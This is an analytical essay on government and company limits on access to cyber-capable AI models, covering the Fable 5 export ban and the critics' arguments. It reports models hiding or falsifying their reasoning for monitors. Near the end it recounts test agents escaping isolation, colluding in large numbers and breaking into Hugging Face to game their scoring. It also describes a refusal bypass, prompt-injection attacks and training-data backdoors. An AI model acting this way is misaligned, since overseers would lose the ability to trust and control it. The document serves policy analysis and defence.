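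All this depends on the provider being able to see what customers do. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, but it exempts some organisations. Only exempt organisations can currently join on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of safety alerts. OpenAI acknowledged in April that it may see less about who is making a request, and why, when the request comes through another company's platform.

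The provider also has to recognise abuse early, because closing an account stops further use but does not take back an exploit the customer has already saved. And the checks have to keep the wrong people out in the first place, which a later section examines. Even so, a provider that notices abuse late can still stop further use, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

### Abilities that nobody has found yet

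A developer's tests before release show what its own staff could get a model to do, but outsiders may get it to do more. OpenAI said it had seen existing models become increasingly capable when sophisticated harnesses gave them more computing time, and concluded that safeguards could not wait for a model to cross some future threshold. Riegler and colleagues cite research in which the same model scored anywhere from 20% to 80% on a set of 89 computing tasks, depending on the harness. A developer that tested with the weakest harness would have badly underestimated what its customers could do with the strongest.

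This uncertainty favours caution because a developer can loosen restrictions later but cannot recall the weights of a dangerous model once they are published. Shevlane added that a model's effects depend partly on other technologies and on how inclined people are to misuse it, both of which can change after release.

OpenAI acted on this reasoning in the summer. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company could not rule out critical abilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. After further tests, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" on 1 September. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company then planned to release Astra broadly but give its most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers first. The early warning was right and the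 extra weeks produced useful evidence, but one case cannot show how often such warnings are right.

Taken alone, this argument would justify withholding every new model, including harmless ones, because no test can establish the most that a model will ever do. It is much stronger when a model already scores close to a dangerous level, as Astra did, and when the developer can say which questions further testing would answer. It also supports withholding weights more than withholding hosted access, because a provider can tighten hosted access later.

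Better harnesses also improve older models, including those that can no longer be withdrawn. In research that Riegler and colleagues cite, an automated search for better harnesses enabled an open-weight model to find ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, all of which the browser's maker confirmed. An attacker gains less from access to a restricted model as harnesses draw more abilities out of the models already available.

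### Acting before the evidence is public

Governments can also argue that they should sometimes stop a model before explaining why. They may learn of a flaw in its safeguards from a confidential report or an intelligence source. Publishing the evidence could teach attackers how to exploit the flaw or expose the source, but waiting until it is safe to publish would leave the model open to misuse.

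The administration's account of June fits that pattern. Officials felt that Amazon's findings gave them enough "proof" of a national security concern, and one senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. David Sacks said the government wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

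To accept this kind of argument, outsiders must trust evidence they cannot see. That is reasonable if the evidence would convince an independent expert, if a mistaken shutdown does less harm than a mistaken delay, and if someone outside the agency checks the decision afterwards. The June order was at least short. But the government's best reason for keeping its evaluation secret has weakened. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, so describing the technique now would give attackers little help with Fable 5.

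### Models that stay inside the company

Some of the people who build AI systems now favour much stricter limits on access. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones. Others think the problem can be fixed.

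The sources worry about the models themselves as well as criminal customers. They say the models have become hard to control in internal tests, and that some hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Outsiders cannot test the models, and the accounts are anonymous, but they come from people with direct knowledge. Some of these people fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety.

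Both companies already use models they have not released. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff relied heavily on a model that did noticeably better than Mythos 5 on many internal tasks. The company described the model as one of many exploratory versions and had no plans to release it.

Keeping a model internal stops hostile customers from using it, provided nobody steals the weights. It does much less to stop a model that misbehaves on its own, because such a model can do harm from inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models had already broken into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have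 prevented that intrusion. If so, OpenAI's internal models were running with less protection than its public ones.

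## The case against bans

Critics of bans on AI models make three arguments. The first is that a ban takes tools away from the people who defend computer networks. The second is that people who lose access to a supervised model move to an unsupervised one. The third is that a rule about a single model doesn't cover the software harness around it, which can create much of the danger. Few of these critics want unlimited access, and they disagree about what to control instead.

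### Bans disarm defenders

On 14 June 2026, two days after the order that took Fable 5 offline, Alex Stamos and other security professionals published an open letter, *On Transparent AI Cyber Protections*. They asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the controls (SC Media, *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*). About 100 people soon signed, from companies including Nvidia, Adobe, Zoom, Google and Sophos (Kahn, *‘Fix this code’*, 2026). They argued that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026).

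The signatories know defensive work well, but few of them could judge the government's evidence. Katie Moussouris, who also signed, wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report on the bypass. She believed she was the only outside expert who had.

The letter's first premise is that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good". Public tests from the spring give this some support. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps in a 32-step simulated attack run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By the end of the month, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher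 than Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks, 71.4% to 68.6%, as Riegler and colleagues note. The simulated network had no active defences, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* pointed out.

But OpenAI can restrict its models too, so a second American company having the same ability does not put it in attackers' hands. In the interview *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, Hendrix (2026) asked Stamos about this premise, and Stamos answered that GPT-5.5 would do the work "and it won't refuse you at all". That claim is too strong, because the standard GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a published flaw in OpenAI's own comparison from May.

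Stamos also conceded that Mythos was "almost certainly" the best model for finding bugs and especially good at writing working exploits. A user can give it the whole Linux kernel, let it search for hours and then ask for a complete chain of exploits. This is expensive. He said Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had spent about $1 million running Mythos on its own code. Fable 5 gave Amazon individual flaws and code to demonstrate them, but Amazon did not claim to have got anything like a complete chain of exploits.

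The premise therefore holds for what the bypass produced, since the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 was among those that found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. It is much weaker as a claim about everything a Mythos-class model can do. mtslive's *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, a newsletter article otherwise sceptical of the ban, rates Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber far ahead of other models at long attacks without human help.

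The premise also goes out of date with each new model. AISI has since built a harder simulated network, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Someone could accept everything in the letter about Fable 5 and still want to restrict the Astra models.

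### Secure code and the "fix this code" bypass

The letter's second premise is that a model cannot write secure code unless it can tell when code is insecure. Stamos explained to Hendrix that a programming model has to review its own work and find the mistakes. If so, removing the ability to find flaws also makes the model worse at ordinary programming.

Moussouris's account of Amazon's experiment shows the difficulty. The researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review open-source programs with publicly known flaws, and new code in which the researchers had planted flaws, for security problems. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to "fix this code" and turned the results, in several manual steps, into scripts that tested whether the repairs worked.

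Moussouris argues that this is everyday work for defenders, who find a flaw, fix it and test the fix. The prompts worked because they were defensive requests, so in her view nobody can remove the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. But an attacker can use the same process because, as Kahn observed, the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it.

Later events partly confirmed Moussouris's view. She wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", but the classifier Anthropic trained in response blocks the technique almost every time. She also predicted that any fix would hurt defenders. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish how much more often. After the model returned, Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*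 that most organisations needing the help would never qualify for Mythos.

Opus 4.8, which takes over blocked requests, also found the flaws in Amazon's report, so the block does little to hinder either defenders or attackers on tasks like Amazon's. It hinders defenders more on difficult debugging, where Fable 5 would have done better.

Developers can sometimes reduce the number of harmless requests they block. Anthropic later retrained Fable 5's biology classifier to block many fewer by describing the harmless uses in more detail, but the classifier still generally blocks dual-use research. Harmless code repair is harder to define, because the same request can help a defender or an attacker.

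AI Village, a group that has run events at the hacker conference DEF CON to expose weaknesses in AI safeguards, helped draft the letter and published its own statement, *On Fable and Export Controls*. The group compares jailbreaks to hallucinations (false answers that a model presents as fact) and calls both fundamental limits of language models. It argues that no developer could meet a standard of perfect resistance to jailbreaks, so a government that demanded it could not apply the rule consistently. The group adds that attackers are exploiting newly reported flaws faster and faster, and that many of the open-source developers who use AI to keep up are not US citizens.

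David Sacks gave the administration's best reply. In a post quoted in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026), he wrote that "Fable is Mythos with guardrails," so if the guardrails fail, the wrong people get Mythos. Officials might therefore worry more about Fable 5 than about another model that could find the same bugs, because a complete failure of Fable 5's safeguards would expose far more than those bugs.

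But Amazon's bypass was only a partial failure of the safeguards. A user who gets one forbidden answer past a classifier is still far from a working attack. mtslive points out that avoiding detection throughout a 32-step network takeover is much harder than avoiding it in a single answer. Sacks's argument would justify an emergency shutdown if someone found a universal jailbreak, but nobody had reported one for Fable 5.

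### Rivals and the value of a few months

The letter's third premise is that America's adversaries are only months behind. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable 5 and Mythos "within months". Stamos told Hendrix that the Chinese open-weight models would be well ahead of Mythos within a year.

On the day of that interview, the Chinese developer Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM 5.2. Stamos guaranteed that it had every capability for which the government had shut down Fable 5, but this was an informed prediction, as he acknowledged that no security evaluations were out yet. The lag of open-weight models had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months measured in 2025, but AISI warned that the narrowing did not show whether they would match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

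Even if the premise is correct, it does not settle the argument. The signatories think a short lead is a reason to give defenders the models immediately. Anthropic designed Project Glasswing around the same short lead but concluded that selected defenders should have the model first. The two sides disagree about whether those defenders could repair enough during a few months of restricted access to justify leaving everyone else without the model.

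The letter's claim that Fable 5 is not unique also weakens its case that the ban harms defenders. If other models can do what Fable 5 does, a defender who loses access to it can use one of them. Stamos acknowledged part of this when he said it was lucky that Fable 5 had been out for only about a week, because few companies had come to depend on it.

He also gave a partial answer, which was that finding bugs is only one defensive job and Fable 5 had looked very promising for others, such as detecting intrusions and automating the centres where security staff handle alerts. A model could be excellent at these jobs even if it was ordinary at finding bugs, the task that alarmed the government. The letter's argument therefore depends on a difference in defensive value that nobody measured in the few days Fable 5 was available.

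### Limits that the signatories accept

The signatories wanted rules based on scientific evaluations, made through a democratic process with input from industry and academia, and enforced openly. They also wanted companies to get time to fix problems, and the government to use its powers only as far as public safety requires. AI Village accepts that states have a right to regulate their companies and technologies. Moussouris would keep some guardrails and remove those most likely to obstruct defenders.

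Stamos would have the government write safety rules only for the ability to create complete, working exploit chains, since finding bugs now takes little effort. He compared the June order with the grounding of an aircraft. When US regulators ground a Boeing plane, the company knows which rule it broke and what it must do to fly again, whereas Anthropic had no written standard to meet.

Such a rule would leave Fable 5 on sale and could still limit Mythos 5 to vetted users, which is close to what Anthropic was already doing. But Stamos doubts such rules would work for long, because he thinks open-weight models will eventually make it pointless to regulate the underlying models. He would rather start with rules for the consumer products built on them.

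### Restriction moves risk

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restrictions can move dangerous activity out of sight. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is mainly concerned about limits on open-weight models. Few countries have the computers to train an advanced model, so downloading one is often the only way for a poorer country to run AI under its own control.

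He predicts three effects when governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative: people use unapproved tools in secret, countries become more dependent on foreign cloud companies, and demand shifts to providers outside Western regulation. Developers lose oversight when users leave hosted models. For example, Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks, but it has no such record for a person who switches to a model on their own computer.

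Gomes cites the US Justice Department's announcement in December 2025 that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Gomes also cites the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a strong open-weight model in January 2025 despite US limits on chip exports, the more than two million public models hosted on Hugging Face by 2025, and a survey in which many security leaders said they suspected staff of using forbidden chatbots.

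This evidence shows that people evade controls and that substitutes exist, but not that restrictions leave total risk unchanged or make it worse. Chip smugglers evade a limit on hardware, and their success is weak evidence of what a criminal does after losing a chatbot account. The number of models on Hugging Face would probably have grown even without restrictions. None of these figures measures how many users switch from a restricted model to an unsupervised one, or how much harm they do before and after switching.

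Reactions to the June order fit his prediction but do not test it. The American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate", and the Japanese lab Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", as Lawfare reported. Both companies had something to sell, and their statements show that they expected customers to be interested but do not show how many customers switched.

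Suppose a ban turns away 100 would-be attackers, and 80 of them switch to a weaker model that nobody monitors. The ban has stopped 20 people and slowed the other 80, but the original provider can no longer catch any of the 80. Whether the public is safer depends on how much weaker the substitute is and how many of the 80 the provider would have caught. Gomes has no estimate of either, and neither do supporters of bans.

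Gomes also argues that limits on open-weight models do not address a weakness in hosted ones. He cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's customization service to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards, by training the model further on as few as ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. This shows that hosting alone does not make a model secure, but a provider, unlike the developer of an open-weight model, can inspect such training or stop offering it.

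He concedes that licences, export controls and access limits can reduce real risks, especially for extreme capabilities or specific threats. He also expects that restrictions would drive away fewer people if governments paired them with monitored cloud services and subsidised access. His argument is therefore stronger against a complete shutdown, such as the June order, than against a vetted programme that leaves a capable public version in place.

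Gomes's preferred alternative, building safeguards into AI chips, is also a form of control. The chips would keep signed records of large training runs and lose some of their abilities if they failed to check in with an authority. Model weights could then circulate more freely. Existing chips would remain outside these controls for years, and Gomes warns that governments could use the controls to suppress legitimate research or commercial competitors.

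### Restriction acts on one part of the system

The June order named two models, but Amazon's finding also involved a prompt, a particular set of programs and people who turned the output into test scripts by hand. Riegler and colleagues use the episode to argue that offensive capability belongs to the model, the harness and the way someone tests them, taken together. In their own experiment, a very small model found planted flaws only with a carefully built harness.

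They think regulators also measure jailbreaks badly. They ran 225 automated attacks on Claude Sonnet 4, and an AI judge counted 40% as successful. One of the researchers read those answers and found no usable harmful instructions. The judge had often counted a well-organised refusal as a success. GPT-4o gave usable harmful answers in 45.8% of attacks. A regulator that rejected every model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have rejected both models despite this difference.

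One person made those judgements in a single pass, so the exact rates are uncertain. Automated graders using a published scoring guide also found GPT-4o much worse, although they did not put Claude's rate at zero. The models are now old, but the mistake would matter for any official deciding how serious a new jailbreak is.

Riegler and colleagues would require whoever controls the system, including people who build harnesses, to assess its capability. EU law does not clearly cover harness builders. Under the European Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a model takes on its provider's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used in the original training, and building a harness uses none. The proposed duty would bind evaluators, companies and government buyers, but it would not stop a criminal from building a harness, which is one reason the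 researchers still call restrictions on models necessary.

They also accept that restrictions buy time, but think this applies only to particular exploits against particular products, since a second company matched Mythos Preview's general level within weeks. They answer the objection that most attackers could not build a good harness by saying that governments worry mainly about state-backed groups and organised criminals, who can build one.

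Later evidence shows that the model still matters a great deal. The security company Irregular tested two OpenAI models on the same sets of challenges, and the newer one did far better. In one set, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and 63% of the easy ones, compared with 17% and 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Riegler and colleagues did not vary model size in their harness experiment, and they explicitly do not claim that systems matter more than models.

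In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) write that AI agents could change the economics of cybercrime. Skilled attackers are scarce, so they concentrate on valuable targets or use crude tools against many. AI agents could tailor attacks to thousands of neglected systems and profit even if most attempts failed. The researchers argue that safeguards and access controls will not prevent this for long, because criminals can use open-weight models, and restricted models can leak or be copied.

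They conclude that defenders should build strong attacking agents of their own, with tight limits on who can use them. Developers would test each version, assign it to a release tier based on its abilities, run the attacking agents only on isolated copies of real networks, and record every action. Developers would then use what the agents learned to train separate defensive agents, which could be released safely.

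Despite its title, the paper is therefore closer to an argument for vetted access than to one against restriction. Its plan also depends on containment, because the researchers' own attacking agents could leak, just as they warn gated models can. In February, they described the discovery of unknown flaws by specially trained agents as "underexplored". By April, Mythos Preview was finding thousands of such flaws, which made defensive use more urgent and a leak more damaging.

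### Where the critics disagree

The critics all dislike broad bans, but some of their arguments weaken others. If most of the danger lies in the harness, most of the defensive value may lie there too, and a hospital that loses Fable 5 could recover much of that value by improving its own tools. The open letter's argument is stronger if the model itself matters, but that is also the best reason to keep the model from attackers.

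Stamos and Gomes also have different people in mind. Stamos wants to put models "in the hands of more American defenders" because he sees a race with China, while Gomes wants poorer countries to depend less on both American and Chinese computing. A programme that admitted every qualified American security team would largely satisfy Stamos but would not reduce that dependence.

Riegler and colleagues also worry about different attackers than Zhuo and colleagues do. Zhuo and colleagues describe profit-seeking criminals who are short of skilled labour, and a strong model would help them a great deal. mtslive expects an amateur to gain far more from Mythos than a state with hundreds of experts. Riegler and colleagues think policy is aimed at well-resourced groups, which need the model least. If amateurs and small criminal gangs would do most of the additional harm, restriction is more useful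 than Riegler and colleagues suggest.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement between opponents and supporters of restriction is about how far a restricted model is ahead of what attackers can already use. A fair test would give the restricted model and a public one the same harness and the same human help. The jailbreak scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies takes this approach. A jailbreak scores zero if a public tool can produce an equivalent result in an equivalent harness, in reasonable time and without extra expertise. Amazon's finding would probably score at or near zero, but a jailbreak that let Fable 5 write complete chains of exploits might score higher.

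The dispute also depends on whether defenders can repair enough software before attackers catch up. Supporters of the open letter assume that wider access would speed up repairs, but an opinion piece in Transformer that called the shutdown reckless also described the capacity to sort and patch flaws as the scarce resource. If maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, a tool that writes and tests reliable repairs will help them more than another tool for finding flaws. But restricting access will give maintainers little extra time if attackers who lose it switch to an unmonitored model that is almost as good.

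## Which risks depend on who the user is

The dispute over Fable 5 concerned people who might use the model to attack others. Restricting who may use a model reduces a risk only if the harm is done through a user's account, so attacks by outsiders and harmful actions by the model itself call for other measures.

| Risk | How the harm comes about | Effect of limiting users | What does more |
|---|---|---|---|
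| Deliberate misuse | A user asks for help with an attack | Lowers it | Monitoring accounts and closing those that abuse the model |
| Jailbreaks | A user's prompts get past the safeguards | Lowers it | Better classifiers, repaired quickly |
| Distillation | A customer collects answers to train a copy | Lowers it, but one large account may suffice | Limits on volume, detection of bulk questioning |
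| Abuse of fine-tuning | A customer trains the refusals away | Lowers it | Inspecting the training examples and testing the result |
| Extraction of private training data | A user gets the model to recite text it has memorised | Lowers it a little | Removing private data before training |
| Prompt injection | An outsider hides instructions in text the model reads | Almost none | Limits on what the model can do with its tools |
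| Poisoned training data | An outsider plants text that the developer trains on | None, except for some backdoors | Control of data sources, tests for hidden behaviour |
| Compromised software components | An attacker breaks into a program connected to the model | None | Fewer connections with narrower permissions |
| Stolen weights | An intruder or insider copies the model | None for a hosted model | Encryption and strict limits on staff access |
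| Leaks of customers' data | An intruder or a mistake exposes stored text | Little, unless an employer keeps its data out | Storing less and deleting it sooner |
| The model's own harmful actions | The model exceeds its task | None, unless nobody may run it | Isolation, monitoring and limits on tools |

### Harm through a user's account

If one user in 10,000 wants to break into other people's networks, a service with a million users has about 100 such people, while a programme with 200 members has about a 2% chance of having at least one. Vetting should reduce that chance, since some attackers will fail the checks and others will not want to give their names. The provider can also watch 200 accounts much more closely than a million.

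How much restricting access helps depends on the harm. The damage from online fraud grows roughly with the number of criminals who have accounts, so turning most of them away prevents most of it. Other harms can come from a single account, whose user can publish a jailbreak that thousands of people then use, or write an exploit that spreads without further help from the model. Someone can also get that access by stealing the login of an honest customer who passed the checks.

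Hurel and colleagues describe a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to scout networks, collect passwords and break in. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations, including healthcare and emergency services. An identity check might have kept this person out or given investigators a name. Monitoring does more because it also covers stolen accounts and approved users who later turn hostile.

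Limiting who can use a model reduces the number of people looking for jailbreaks and the number who can use one once it circulates, but it leaves the underlying weakness in place. Repairing the safeguard protects against every user at once, as Anthropic's new classifier did after Amazon's report. However, jailbreaks are hard to fix permanently, and a later section explains why.

Customer checks also make distillation harder, though a rival may use false accounts. According to Hurel and colleagues, OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek might have copied its models through large-scale automated questioning, by misusing ordinary customer access rather than breaking in. In a post dated 30 September 2026 on its *Security* news page, OpenAI says it disrupted another coordinated campaign. Limits on query volume work even against customers who have passed every check.

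Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples). A hostile customer can use this to remove the model's refusals, as in the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Offering fine-tuning only to a few known companies reduces the danger. The provider can reduce it more by inspecting the examples and testing the new version before the customer gets it, because even an honest company may have bought its examples from a contractor it knows little about.

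Vetted users often get deeper access than the public, which makes their accounts more valuable to a thief. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for the outside organisations that test models for dangerous abilities. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its safety classifiers learns which attacks get past them. Some evaluators also see log-probabilities, the model's numerical scores for possible next words, which can reveal details of its size and design.

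Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators are unlikely to leak such information, and that companies should give them more access than evaluators have now. They suggest accounts that expire automatically, permissions that cover only the evaluator's task, and interfaces for studying a model's internals without receiving its weights. These measures limit what a trusted user can do.

Users can also probe a model for private information. A model memorises some of its training text, and the right prompt may get it to repeat a passage word for word. Hurel and colleagues cite research that recovered part of the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Fewer people will try this if access is restricted, but if a hospital's records are in the training data, an approved user could still extract them, perhaps by accident. Removing the records before training avoids the problem regardless of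 who the users are.

### A stranger's email to a vetted bank

A hypothetical bank gives 400 employees an AI assistant that can read their email, search customer files and send messages. The bank has verified the employees' identities, they log in with physical security keys, and the model's provider has approved the bank as a customer. A stranger then sends an employee what looks like an advertisement, with an instruction to the assistant hidden in the text.

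The employee asks the assistant to summarise the day's urgent mail. The software around the model fetches the new messages and adds their text to the model's input, next to the employee's request. The model cannot reliably separate that request from the text of the messages. If it treats the stranger's sentence as a request, it may search the customer files and send the results to an outside address. The bank's other systems will carry out each step because it comes from a verified employee's session.

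The customer files have left the bank even though every check on users worked. The bank's records show an approved employee using an approved tool.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant, had a weakness of this kind. In early 2025, researchers at Aim Security Labs discovered that an outside email with hidden instructions could make Copilot leak private data, including internal files and messages. Hurel and colleagues, who recount the discovery, call the flaw, known as EchoLeak, an indirect prompt injection because the attacker reached the model through content rather than its chat window.

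*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports how often indirect prompt injections succeed. Gray Swan, an AI security company, held a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each of the 41 scenarios combined an ordinary task, such as fixing code or sorting email, with a place where an attacker could plausibly insert text. The attacker had to make the model take a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in its final answer.

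In one scenario, a fake marketing email was meant to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack worked, the user saw a normal summary of the other messages. Many assistants keep a log of their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues think these logs are too long and complicated for most people to check effectively.

The participants succeeded against every model, 8,648 times in total. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that a stranger writing to a bank would usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single message, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

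Even a low success rate can be a problem when attempts are easy to repeat. If each email had an independent 0.5% chance of working, a stranger who sent 200 different emails would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This is only a rough illustration, because real attempts are not independent. An attacker can learn from failures, and a bank can block a suspicious sender.

Newer models have replaced most of those in the contest. Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a three-week bug bounty for prompt injections against agents running in the harnesses companies use in their products. Several leading developers are paying for the bounty, which suggests that they do not consider prompt injection solved.

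The bank's choice of model probably matters more here than its choice of users. In the contest, injection attacks succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Claude Opus 4.5, and a model's general ability was only weakly linked to its resistance to injection. A ban could therefore make the bank less secure if it left the bank with a more vulnerable model. Vetted access can also add risk if the bank uses a version without cybersecurity classifiers, which has one fewer barrier against an injected instruction to attack the bank's own network.

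The bank could give the assistant to 40 employees instead of 400, which would leave fewer inboxes to attack. It would reduce the risk more by limiting what the assistant may do after reading a stranger's text. For example, it could require an employee to approve every message to an outside address, or stop the assistant that reads incoming mail from opening customer files. A stranger could still mislead the model, but would get less information out of it.

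These limits stop theft better than they stop small, damaging mistakes. An email assistant marks messages as read all day, so a rule against unusual actions would not have prevented the missed contract deadline. The bank would still need people to check important mail themselves.

### Poisoned training data and backdoors

An attacker can also tamper with a model before it has any users. Developers train large language models partly on text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. In a poisoning attack, someone plants text there to teach the model an unwanted behaviour. The aim is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. The model seems normal in ordinary tests because the testers do not know the phrase.

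Earlier research assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. That would make large models hard to poison, because they train on so much text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

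With 250 poisoned documents in their training data, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. One hundred documents were too few. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models did not protect the largest ones, even though the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. One person could easily publish 250 web pages, so developers of large models have much less reason to think that the size of their datasets protects them.

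The experiment did not show that anyone can poison a leading model this easily. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, so they did not test whether a developer's filters would have caught them. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters. They chose gibberish because it is easy to measure during training, not because it is especially dangerous. In another test, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

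Souly and colleagues also tested a more worrying behaviour in fine-tuning, training a version of Meta's Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless they included the trigger. They repeated some of this work on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Again, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data.

Restricting who can use a model could help against a backdoor that makes it give harmful answers when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Whoever wants the harmful answer has to send the trigger, so an attacker who planted the backdoor but cannot get an account gains nothing from it. Restrictions do not help if the trigger makes the model fail for innocent users, because an attacker can place the phrase in a web page or email that the model will read. Unlike a jailbreak or a prompt injection, poisoning changes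 the model itself, so it affects every later customer, including vetted ones.

Developers can do more by controlling who supplies their training data, including the outside contractors who write fine-tuning examples. Souly and colleagues identify these contractors as a possible route for an attacker, and call for more research on defences. Testing for hidden behaviour also helps, but it is hard without knowing the trigger.

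### Stolen weights, connected software and customers' data

To steal a hosted model's weights, a thief has to get into the provider's systems or already work there. Hurel and colleagues cite the case of a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged in 2025 with stealing trade secrets about the data centres where the company trains its models. The charges concerned technical information, not a finished model, but an insider could take weights in much the same way, and checks on Google's customers would make no difference in either case.

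RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit, keeping them on secure servers instead of local devices, and limiting access to staff whose roles require it. The last measure restricts access by the developer's employees. Restricting customers' access protects weights only when customers would otherwise receive a copy, as the approved researchers did with LLaMA.

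Attackers can also enter through other programs a company connects to its AI system. In August 2025, Google's threat researchers reported that attackers had stolen tokens, which work like saved logins, from the sales chatbot Drift. Companies had connected Drift to their customer records at Salesforce, a business software provider. According to Hurel and colleagues, the attackers used the tokens to copy large volumes of those records, looking especially for passwords and cloud access keys.

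Limiting who could chat with Drift would not have stopped the attackers, because they used the chatbot's own permissions. A company can reduce this risk by connecting fewer programs, giving each one access only to the records it needs, and making the tokens expire quickly.

Text that customers enter can leak from the provider's computers through an intrusion or a mistake. An employer's chatbot ban, such as Samsung's, works well against this because the provider cannot leak text that staff never enter. But turning some customers away does not make the remaining customers' data any safer. Vetting and monitoring customers may even make a leak worse, since vetting can involve collecting passports and company records, and monitoring for misuse requires the provider to keep more of what customers type.

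Storing less data and deleting it sooner would reduce the damage from a leak, but would also leave the provider with less evidence when it investigates an abusive account. Anthropic exempts some vetted organisations from its data retention rule, which is one way to handle this conflict but weakens supervision of those organisations.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. An unreleased research model carried out most of the break-in. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI ran it with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to see what the models could do, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

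*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, since OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

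The agents escaped their test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained some private data and login details for internal services. METR concluded that the attack was aimed mainly at finding out how the scoring worked, and less at stealing the answers. Many of the agents already had the code they needed but were working on the assumption that the scoring program would reject it because they had cheated to get it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check for cheating, so the attack did not raise their scores.

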